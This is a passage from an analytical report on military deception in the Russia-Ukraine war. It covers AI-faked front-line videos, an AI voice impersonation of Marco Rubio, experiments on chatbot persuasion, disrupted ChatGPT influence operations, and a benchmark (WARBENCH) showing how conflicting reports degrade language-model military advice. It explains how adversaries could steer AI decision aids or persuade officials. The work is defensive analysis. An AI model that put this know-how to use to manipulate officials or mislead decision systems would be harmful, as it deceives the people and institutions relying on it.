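People familiar with the Kremlin told the newspaper that Putin's demand for breakthroughs gives commanders a reason to invent them. One said that a claim passes from colonel to general to the General Staff and then to Putin, and by then the troops are already retreating. The staff then writes new orders as if the troops held the town and could attack the next one. This is the closest the reporting comes to a military decision based on fabricated evidence, and it harmed the army that fabricated it. The account comes from one anonymous source, who was describing false reports in general, most of which need no AI. Wadenstrom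 compared this habit of false reporting with the padding of Soviet cotton figures.

The Russian command may have begun to punish officers who use AI to fake advances. In early December the military analyst Rob Lee said that it had removed a regiment commander near Dobropillia, reportedly for presenting AI-altered videos as evidence of advances. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) adds that ISW could not confirm the report or tell whether the case was isolated.

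### What a false claim of control could change

Journalists and officials who can't visit the front rely on a few mapping groups to know where it is. If one group accepted a faked video supporting a Russian claim, its readers would see the new line on the map as independent confirmation. The fakes do not seem to have moved the main maps much. Putin said that Russian forces captured 1,301 square kilometres in September 2026. According to UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, the pro-Russian mapping project Slivochny Kapriz put the gain at 177 square kilometres, and ISW calculated that Russia had lost more ground than it took. UNITED24 is backed by the Ukrainian state but has no influence over the pro-Russian map.

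A deceiver who could edit a map would not need a video. ISW (2025) admitted that an unauthorised edit had appeared on its interactive map on the night of 15 November 2025. It removed the edit before work began the next day.

Fabricated evidence may also affect decisions through morale. Soldiers who believe that the next town has fallen may fear encirclement and leave a position they could have held. Other synthetic videos target morale more directly. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) describe a widely shared clip in which a despairing Ukrainian soldier films a trench full of dead and wounded men. The forensic company Sensity AI identified it as AI-generated. Many real soldiers have seen such trenches, so viewers already had reason to believe that such scenes occur. But a general loss of morale is not a specific decision, and nobody has linked the clip to a unit that abandoned its position.

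Foreign governments are the most important audience. A government that expects Ukraine to lose soon may think further weapons a waste, and may find it unreasonable for Ukraine to refuse to give up a town it has supposedly already lost. On 3 July 2026 Putin held a staged meeting with commanders at which he greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostiantynivka. Russian sources posted at least four suspect videos of soldiers waving flags there that day and the next. Putin then telephoned US President Donald Trump. According to the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov, Putin stressed the capture of the town and said that Ukraine's European partners had a false picture of the front.

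This operation nearly passes the five-part test. Trump had authority over American aid, the call was a direct route to him, and his replies would have given Putin some feedback. The decision Putin wanted from that particular call is less clear. Bern concludes that the Kremlin used the claim to shape the administration's perceptions, but does not identify an American decision that changed because of it. Even if the call had an effect, the videos' contribution is uncertain, because Putin could have told Trump the same thing without them.

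In mid-November, ISW judged that the Kremlin was still using false front-line reports to press its most extreme demands in peace talks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026). A negotiator who believed these reports would bargain from a weaker position than the real front line warranted.

### A surrendering president and a false secretary of state

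In 2022, hackers put a fake video of Zelensky's surrender on a news site, but it lasted less than a day. The Ukrainian government had warned on 2 March that Russia might fake such a video, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. Logically, a fact-checking company, reports that Zelensky denied the video on his official Telegram channel on 16 March, the day it appeared. Meta then removed it from its platforms. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply quickly, but warned that later fakes might be better made.

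The Zelenskyy deepfake might have failed even with better image quality. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reports that the hackers also put the surrender message into a television channel's running text, so a viewer could have seen two outlets that appeared to agree. But soldiers could still ask their officers whether the order was real, and the hackers had no control over the answer.

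The impersonation of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, took longer to expose. In mid-June 2025 an unknown person created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". According to an internal State Department warning quoted in CBS News's *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. An AI imitation of Rubio's voice made the messages more believable. The department sent the warning to all its embassies and consulates on 3 July, more than two weeks after the account appeared. The Washington Post broke the story on about 8 July, and Fortune (2025) carried the Associated Press's account.

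Goldman (2025) noted that there was no public evidence that any recipient fell for the messages. The messages were reportedly meant to extract something from the recipients, which makes the episode closer to espionage than to reflexive control. But a similar call could be used for reflexive control. For example, a foreign minister who believed that Washington was about to drop a demand might change a negotiating position before checking.

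The difference in speed probably has more to do with the audience than the technology. Millions of people, including Zelensky himself, could examine the Zelensky video, but only one office hears a voicemail to a minister, and it may be too embarrassed to disclose it. Private fakes may therefore go unexposed for longer than public ones and are probably more common than the known cases suggest.

Open-source analysts, who work from public footage and data, now expose many of the battlefield videos within days. ISW (2026) voiced suspicion about flag videos from Kostiantynivka on 15 June, the day they appeared. A Ukrainian military news site described the soldier inserted into the July clip from the village of Bilyi Kolodiaz as AI-generated the day after the clip appeared. On 15 November, a Russian military blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka. Two days later, *Russian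 forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reported that ISW regarded the clip as AI-doctored.

Exposing a fake has not always stopped the claim it supported. The Russian Ministry of Defence announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodiaz a week after the clip, although the Ukrainian General Staff said Russian troops were still 10 kilometres away. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that the Kremlin faces no domestic pressure to correct such claims. If the intended audience is Russian generals or television viewers, a debunking by foreign analysts may never reach them.

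### Agreement across channels

In the invented battle, a second report persuaded the defender to move the reserve only if it appeared independent of the first. For the same reason, the realism of a single video matters less than it seems. Suppose an officer receives a flawless video of enemy soldiers on a bridge. The officer can radio the unit holding the bridge, look at a drone feed or ask the neighbouring brigade. Each source would contradict the video, however realistic, unless the deceiver had faked that source too, at the right moment.

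Generative AI can produce fakes that are consistent with one another, but it can't by itself get them into official channels. An officer who receives a forged supply request can check with the office that supposedly issued it, which will have no record of it.

Three ordinary precautions make the access problem harder:

- Secure communications check a message by its encryption keys, so a perfect imitation of a general's voice still fails if it arrives without the right key.
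- A call-back procedure requires the recipient to end the conversation and ring a number already on file.
- Independent sensors, such as a headquarters' own drones, give it evidence that did not pass through the enemy's hands.

People often skip these precautions, and senior US officials did so in 2025. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, had created a Signal group chat that accidentally included a journalist and was later used to share information about strikes on Yemen. Foreign ministers therefore had good reason to think that a senior American might contact them on Signal. In Leonenko's terms, the Americans' own habits had weakened the filter the impostor had to pass.

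Several channels can also agree because one chain of command supplies them all. In July, a foreign official could have heard about Kostiantynivka from Putin, the Russian Ministry of Defence and several videos. These all came from the Russian side, although they would look like many sources. The United States could check the claims against its own intelligence, but a smaller government might have to rely on an ally or a published map.

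Forgers may target satellite images next. Bern reports that an AI tool in Google Earth let users alter satellite imagery by typing a prompt, and that people appeared to have made fake pictures of military sites despite Google's terms of use. Bern describes Russian use of altered satellite images as a likely development but cites no case of it. Such pictures would probably work better on journalists and the public than on a ministry that buys images directly from a satellite operator, because the ministry knows where its files came from and can order a second picture from a competitor.

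### Detection by people and by software

Software rated ten of ISW's 35 videos as altered with high confidence. Nobody knows how many of the other 25 are fake, so the 29 per cent it flagged is not its detection rate. Bern warns that suspected footage increasingly gets past commercial software that examines pixels, although visible mistakes remain common.

People have caught several fakes by looking for those mistakes. The soldier at Bilyi Kolodiaz was far too large for the landscape and then vanished. In the Dobropillia video, which the Russian Ministry of Defence circulated, a flag suddenly seems to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge. Ruslan Leviev, head of the open-source investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, said neither video compression nor a sensor error could explain this. But these are only the fakes that people noticed, so they don't show how often better ones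 go undetected.

One small example suggests that general-purpose AI models are unreliable at detecting AI-generated video. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, gave Google's Gemini a recruiting advertisement from Russian military television. Much of the advertisement was obviously AI-generated to a human viewer, but Gemini judged some of the generated clips to be unaltered original footage.

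Even a good detector would cause trouble in a headquarters. Suppose a staff receives 1,000 clips a day, ten of them fake, and its software catches nine of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of the genuine clips. It will flag about 50 genuine clips and nine fakes, so roughly 85 per cent of its warnings will be false. Officers may then ignore the warnings, or dismiss true reports that have been flagged.

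The possibility of forgery also gives people an excuse to reject genuine evidence. *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes Russian commentators who allege that intercepted calls between Russian soldiers and their relatives are AI fakes. Some of the calls may be fake, but commentators can make the accusation without proof.

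Even a perfect AI detector would also miss deception that uses real footage. In September the Russian Ministry of Defence presented real footage from 2025 as current to deny that Ukraine had liberated several settlements, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia publishes old videos to deny Ukrainian liberation of frontline settlements* (2026).

### Overloading a staff

A deceiver can gain from fakes that nobody believes, because a staff still has to spend time rejecting them. Komov called this overload.

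Suppose a staff can check ten reports an hour and receives eight genuine ones. A deceiver adds four false reports an hour. The staff recognises every false report, but the backlog grows by two reports an hour. After six hours, twelve reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 72 minutes before anyone checks it.

The delay can help or hurt the deceiver, depending on what the target does while it waits. In the invented battle the reserve starts in the south, so an attacker who is really going north would benefit. The attacker would only have to keep a true report of northern activity in the queue for an hour or so, without convincing the defender of anything. If the attacker were going south, the delay would leave the reserve where the attacker didn't want it.

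AI makes it easier to flood a headquarters with false reports, since producing four different, plausible reports an hour would once have taken several forgers. But nobody has documented a case of AI-generated material slowing a headquarters down. The 35 videos ISW reported over three months average about one every two and a half days, too few to overwhelm a staff. Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says* reports more than 1,000 synthetic videos, but their makers aimed stories of a collapsing front at soldiers and hostile portrayals of Ukrainian refugees at Western viewers. These videos were meant to persuade people, and most would never be among the reports a military staff has to assess.

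Staffs also have a simple defence, which is to check trusted channels first and leave social media until later. But this delays true reports, such as a villager's message about an approaching column, and so lets the deceiver close one of the staff's sources.

### More eyes, or more to feed them

Many analysts think that drones and satellites have made deception much harder, because an army can no longer hide a brigade or pretend for long to hold a town. Events in Ukraine give this view some support. On 1 September Putin said that Russian forces had taken Svyatohirsk. Six days later Andriy Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, published a video of himself talking calmly in the town. ISW (2026) had seen no evidence of Russian forces within 13 kilometres of it.

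More sensors, however, also give a deceiver more ways to pass on false information, as Ionov and the game theorists Hendricks and McAfee would expect. Flag planting depends on surveillance, since the soldier crosses the line to appear on a drone's camera. ISW also describes the front as "opaque" and difficult to map, because small Russian groups infiltrate to feign a rapid advance while the army barely moves. An analyst can see those soldiers clearly on camera and still be unsure who controls the ground.

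Whether fabricated footage can deceive a commander depends largely on who controls the sensor. A Ukrainian brigade that flies its own drone over a village can ignore a Russian video of the village. To deceive the brigade through its drone feed, the Russians would need physical decoys or access to the drone's data link, neither of which a video generator provides. People in a distant capital, or in a Russian headquarters that relies on reports from subordinates, may see only the footage that whoever is making the claim chose to send. So far, AI fakes have mostly gone to people in that position.

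Biletskyi's rebuttal was a video of a soldier in a town, the same kind of footage Russian units had been faking all summer. It was convincing because it matched ISW's information from other sources about the nearest Russian positions, and because Russia could have disproved it by showing troops who were really there.

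## Can AI talk officials into a decision?

Unlike a forged video, a language model can answer an officer's doubts in conversation. Large experiments have found that language models change people's opinions, but almost all the participants were members of the public paid to take part. They had little at stake and no reason to think that an enemy was talking to them.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

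*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

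On average, the conversations moved opinion about 9 points towards the model's side. GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

The researchers also measured how much various changes added to the effect:

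| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| A second model that picks the most promising reply, added to open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| The same second model, added to commercial models | 0.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 points |
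| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The second model had learned from earlier conversations to predict which of several draft replies would change the listener's view most. With its help, a small open-weight model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation can therefore get most of the effect without the largest models.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims and more mistakes. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling one model to invent information produced more false claims without changing more minds. A controller could probably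 persuade just as well with true statements, which the target's staff would find harder to refute.

### Chatbots against human speakers

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2 per cent higher than when two people debated without them.

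The paper also gives this result as 64.4 per cent (1.812 ÷ 2.812), which is how often GPT-4 with personal details would be the more persuasive of the two opponents, excluding ties. The figure is not the share of people who changed their minds.

The study cannot establish that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, although it became well known as evidence for personalisation. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the details. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues replaced that result in *Author Correction* with an estimate that the details raised the odds by 48.7 per cent. The plausible range, from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher, includes no effect.

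Other experiments suggest that tailoring messages to individuals adds little persuasive power. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive on average than untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. These results should lower expectations of the profiles that GoLaxy reportedly built of American politicians. But the experiments used facts such as age and party, and sometimes a short statement of the person's views. A government with someone's private letters would know much more about what might persuade them.

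Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI models with a human advocate in persuading people that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. Conversations with four models raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the human.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising, in which a human appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections, while a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 words. In Salvi and colleagues' live debates, GPT-4 without personal details about its opponent was not significantly more or less persuasive than a human, and the humans were ordinary participants with no training as negotiators or diplomats. How a language model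 would compare with a skilled envoy remains untested.

Chen and colleagues also told their models to argue with facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments. This raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.174 to 0.203 but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.204 to 0.110. Stronger models have appeared since, and a technique that works on one model may fail on its successor.

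### From opinions to actions

A controller needs the target to act, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI can prompt action in 14,779 British adults, using newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with chats about a neutral topic.

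Supplying information about the issue changed opinions well but gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested (16.2 points). Letting the model combine all the strategies gained the most (23.7 points). The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and its effect on signing, but a modest correlation would have been hard to detect with only eight strategies, whose effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of one another.

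Their further analysis, which is more useful for judging military risk, found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A controller might therefore do better to look for an official who already favours a withdrawal and give them a reason to propose it now than to try to convert one who opposes it. This agrees with Chotikul's point that confirming a belief is easier than changing one.

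Special training can also make models more persuasive, although studies disagree about which kind works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 Americans short texts on ten political issues. Training a small open-weight model on examples of persuasive arguments raised the average change of opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added no measurable gain. The 2025 British experiments found almost the reverse. Training a model to copy successful conversations barely helped, but choosing among replies by their predicted effect did help. Dalmiere and colleagues measured only opinions, so their results may not carry over to actions.

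The experiment closest to a staff officer's work is reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), which came partly from the US Army Research Laboratory. The 320 participants judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

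In one experiment, people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. Further analysis suggested this was because the explanations led people to accept wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. Extremely persuasive wording seemed to weaken this effect and made people slower to decide. All the explanations were sincere, so the experiment did not test deception. Even so, a controller who wanted an officer to accept bad advice might do better with a calm explanation than with a passionate appeal.

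### Would officials respond the same way?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model can persuade serving officers, diplomats, intelligence analysts or legislators. Marusich and colleagues recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The Taiwan wargame compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models, but it did not test whether a model could change an expert's mind.

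Officials should be harder to persuade in some respects. Many hold firm views on the matters they decide, and Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no longer significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. But that comparison used only a third of their debates, and the estimate ranged from 15 per cent lower odds to 216 per cent higher, so it can't establish that firm opinions protect people. An officer who wrongly moves a brigade may also lose a battle and their career, while someone who signs a petition risks very little.

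An official's colleagues provide another safeguard. Suppose three ministers decide by majority whether to suspend arms deliveries, and each has a 30 per cent chance of voting for suspension. If they decide independently, the chance of a majority for suspension is about 22 per cent. An adversary's chatbot that raises one minister's chance by 20 percentage points, to 50 per cent, raises the chance of a majority by only about 8 points, to 30 per cent. The effect would be larger if that minister then persuaded the others, who would hear the argument from a colleague they trust.

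Other features of an official's job could make persuasion easier. Officials work under time pressure and are used to dense, factual briefings, which resemble the style that worked best in the British experiments. In those experiments, the model did not pose as someone the participants trusted. A model posing as an ally's ambassador would benefit from the ambassador's credibility, as the person who imitated Marco Rubio's voice tried to benefit from his.

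Some officials also ask chatbots for advice, so nobody has to trick them into a conversation. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (*Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026) simulated conversations in which users wanted only information or advice. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63 per cent of human comments on the same questions. They counted any logical argument as a persuasive technique, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds, and they did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. A foreign government would benefit only if it could influence what the chatbot recommends.

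### Months of contact with one person

Persuasion experiments usually consist of a single conversation, but a recruiter or a fraudster may stay in touch for months. In a romance or investment scam, the fraudster becomes a friend or lover before mentioning money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign. One group often made contact by replying to golf posts from American men in their forties who worked in medicine.

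Victims of such scams can hand over their savings, a much more serious decision than signing a petition. They decide for themselves, using reasons the fraudster has supplied, so the fraud resembles reflexive control on a small scale. Long contact gives the fraudster constant feedback and time to recover from a mistake. It might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade within a month, though none of these experiments tested that.

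Fraudsters can pursue anyone who replies, but a controller may need to persuade one particular official. Suppose one person in 500 would eventually do something harmful after months of friendly messages. A fraudster who writes to 10,000 people can expect 20 victims. An intelligence service that would accept any of 1,000 ministry employees as a source can expect two. A controller who needs one particular general has a 0.2 per cent chance of success.

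AI could make the first two operations much larger, because a model can keep up thousands of friendships, far more than one person can. It would help the controller less, since the controller already has enough staff to write to one general. Many officials must report contact with foreigners, and a friend who never agrees to meet will eventually look suspicious.

The more plausible danger is therefore that an adversary recruits someone near the decision-maker. An aide who has come to trust an online friend could pass that friend's arguments to a general for months and report how the general responded. The evidence on fraud makes this credible, but it does not show how much AI adds, since romance scams succeeded before language models existed.

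### The false fronts of October 2026

The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 are better evidence of what governments and their contractors do with these tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed mainly at readers of news about the US-Iran war. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they recruited local people who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. These employees appear to have produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio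 recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some material seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Some false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

Issuing a denial takes a ministry some time and may spread the claim to people who had not heard it. But officials who deny a claim have examined and rejected it, so a denial is poor evidence that the forgery influenced a decision.

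NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

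If the operators' account is true, the politician responded to a real event that somebody had staged, and checking would only have confirmed that it happened. The hoax still does not meet the five-part test. A school's decision to hold an event commits no forces, money or policy, and a single member of the European Parliament cannot close a border. It is also unclear whether the operators had a Polish decision in mind when they wrote to schools in Peru.

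The operators' own account may also be unreliable. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Wadenstrom described the same habit in the Russian security service's reporting on Ukraine. AI may have made it easier for these operators to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write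 articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

OpenAI found that placing stories in established media reached more people than using fake social media accounts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* similarly describes AI-enabled campaigns that mass-produced poor content and got minimal engagement. An editor who accepts an article gives it credibility that anonymous comments lack, so the operators who placed stories used AI to get past a few editors. But neither campaign appears to have sought a particular decision from a government, and OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models.

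### How public opinion could affect a war

Public opinion affects military decisions when a government needs something from its people, such as recruits or votes. The experiments measure average effects, which are enough in these cases.

Mobilisation is the most direct example. If an army calls up 200,000 people and an enemy campaign persuades an extra 5 per cent to stay away, the army loses 10,000 soldiers, enough for two or three brigades. The petition experiments suggest that such a campaign would work best on people who already wanted to avoid service. However, refusing a call-up can lead to prison, and nobody has tested persuasion on a choice with such serious penalties. Russia's attempts to discourage Ukrainian recruits in 2022 failed.

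Public opinion affects allies' support more slowly, because legislatures have to approve money year after year. Much of the Western aid to Ukraine passes through Poland, so a lasting quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians would benefit Russia. An adversary can also try to weaken an opponent over the longer term. OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that generated comments claiming that new AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans could hold that view without foreign influence, so it would be difficult to tell whether the comments affected any decision to build.

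An adversary has the most to gain from persuading voters in a close election. Suppose 10 million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 votes. The adversary would have to switch just over 50,000 voters. If a conversation changes the vote of 10 people in 100 on the day, and 40 per cent of that effect survives until the election a month later, the adversary needs about 1.25 million conversations. A language model could easily hold that many, but 1.25 million voters would have to spend several minutes discussing politics with it, most of them without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as a critical obstacle outside the laboratory.

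If the margin were a tenth as large, 125,000 conversations would be enough, and an adversary could concentrate on the few districts that decide the result. The adversary would know the date of the vote in advance and could use polls to track its progress, and the effect might last for years. But voters choose a government rather than a policy, so a candidate who promised to end military aid might win and then continue it after seeing the intelligence reports.

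## Can an adversary mislead the AI systems that advise commanders?

An adversary who can't talk a general into a decision may still be able to mislead the software the general consults. Leonenko argued in 1995 that a computer may expose a trick because it is fast and accurate, or let one succeed because it lacks intuition. According to Thomas, Leonenko had in mind reconnaissance equipment and especially weapons guidance systems, which Leonenko called "impassive in assessing what is occurring". He concluded that armies had to act against these machines as well as people.

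AI systems can be harder to deceive than people with some tricks and easier with others. If two reports place the same tank battalion in towns 80 kilometres apart within ten minutes, software that compares every report with every other will detect the contradiction, while a tired officer may miss it. But a sentry looking at a row of decoy tanks might wonder why there are no tracks in the mud behind them. Software that has learned only the shape of a tank will count the decoys as real.

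Thomas gives the decoys that drew NATO fire in Kosovo in 1999 as an example of deceived machines. He distinguishes the sensors that observe the battlefield from the people who interpret the sensor data. A decoy that fools the sensors will usually mislead the people too, unless they have another source. Thomas does not say how many strikes hit decoys, so the case doesn't show how much the decoys protected. It also predates software that interprets sensor data and recommends what to do.

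### Software in headquarters

Armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. Early systems followed hand-written rules, while newer ones learn patterns from data, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). For example, MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, sound sensors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. It can pick out vehicles and buildings, alert users under conditions they set, and answer questions in plain English. Much of this description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing. They also report that Clearview AI, which claims to have collected 2 billion face images from Russian social media, has offered its facial recognition software to Ukraine.

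American officers have used language models to help draft plans. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that one team in a July 2025 war game at the US Army War College used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) describes growing American use of AI in military decisions but gives no figures. Armed forces keep many details secret, so the public record in late 2026 shows what companies offer more clearly than what commanders rely on.

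Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Similarly, a deception that works on one type often won't work on another. A dummy tank might fool software that recognises vehicles in images, but it would mislead a language model only if the report the model reads mentions a tank.

### False reports in WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models give military advice when some of their information is wrong. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, mostly civil wars or insurgencies, with the names of countries, places and people removed. Scenarios drawn from very large wars cover a single engagement. One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for the capital of Chad. Government troops short of ammunition must reopen the road to the airport, but rebels hold a tall building beside it, next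 to a crowded maternity hospital. The model has to write its own plan.

Researchers tested nine models in early 2026. Three were commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. After the models had made a first attempt at every scenario, the researchers put them through four stress tests.

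| Stress test | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Dilemmas such as an enemy position beside a hospital | The best model followed the law in 92% of cases, the worst in 31% |
| Weak hardware | Small models, compressed to run faster | The decision quality of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini fell from 0.22 to 0.12 |
| Bad information | Details removed, or replaced with conflicting reports | With 40% conflicting reports, the best model fell from 0.84 to 0.48 |
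| Reasoning | Models reasoned step by step before answering | Decision quality rose by an average of 0.02 |

The third test bears most directly on deception. When Li and colleagues deleted 40 per cent of the sentences in a scenario, the decision quality of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they instead replaced 40 per cent of the details with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible, decision quality fell to 0.48, a drop more than three times as large.

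When sources contradicted each other, the models tended to follow one version of events arbitrarily instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious. This makes their advice worse, but it doesn't give an opponent much control, because the opponent can't know which version the models will follow. The models' response to missing information would be more useful to an opponent. When they had troop numbers but no information about terrain and civilians, they often reduced the decision to a comparison of numbers. An opponent who knew this could influence their advice by choosing which troops to show.

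Li and colleagues replaced details at random, so they measured how much bad information harms the advice. They did not test whether anyone could steer it towards a chosen decision. In Chotikul's terms, their results are about the destructive form of reflexive control. A deceiver who chose the false reports carefully might do more damage than random replacements, or might fail because the model relied on the true reports instead.

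### How far to trust the scores

Li and colleagues measured decision quality by scoring each plan out of ten and dividing by ten. Plans could get up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces well, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. The scores were averages of marks given by three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. These three were also among the nine models tested, so each helped to mark its own plans.

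The judges worked from checklists that experts in military law had written. To check the method, Li and colleagues compared the verdicts of five models with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. The models agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time when they used the checklists and 71 per cent when they didn't. But this comparison tested only judgements of whether a plan broke the law. It doesn't show that the models can judge how good a plan is, which the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 is supposed to measure.

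There is also no human score to compare with. Any staff would plan worse if two-fifths of its information were false, and an experienced staff's score might also drop by 0.36. The result shows that the models are vulnerable to conflicting reports, but not that they are more vulnerable than the officers they advise.

One of the published answers illustrates what Leonenko meant by intuition. In the scenario based on Chad, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed making the rebels think attack helicopters were coming so that they would leave the roof. Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know helicopters couldn't attack in the severe dust storm. The plan mentioned the storm but didn't account for what the rebels could see.

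OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since early 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models a few months later, but its 519 questions covered the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. A model that knows all these rules could still be misled into recommending a lawful attack on an empty field.

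### Planted articles

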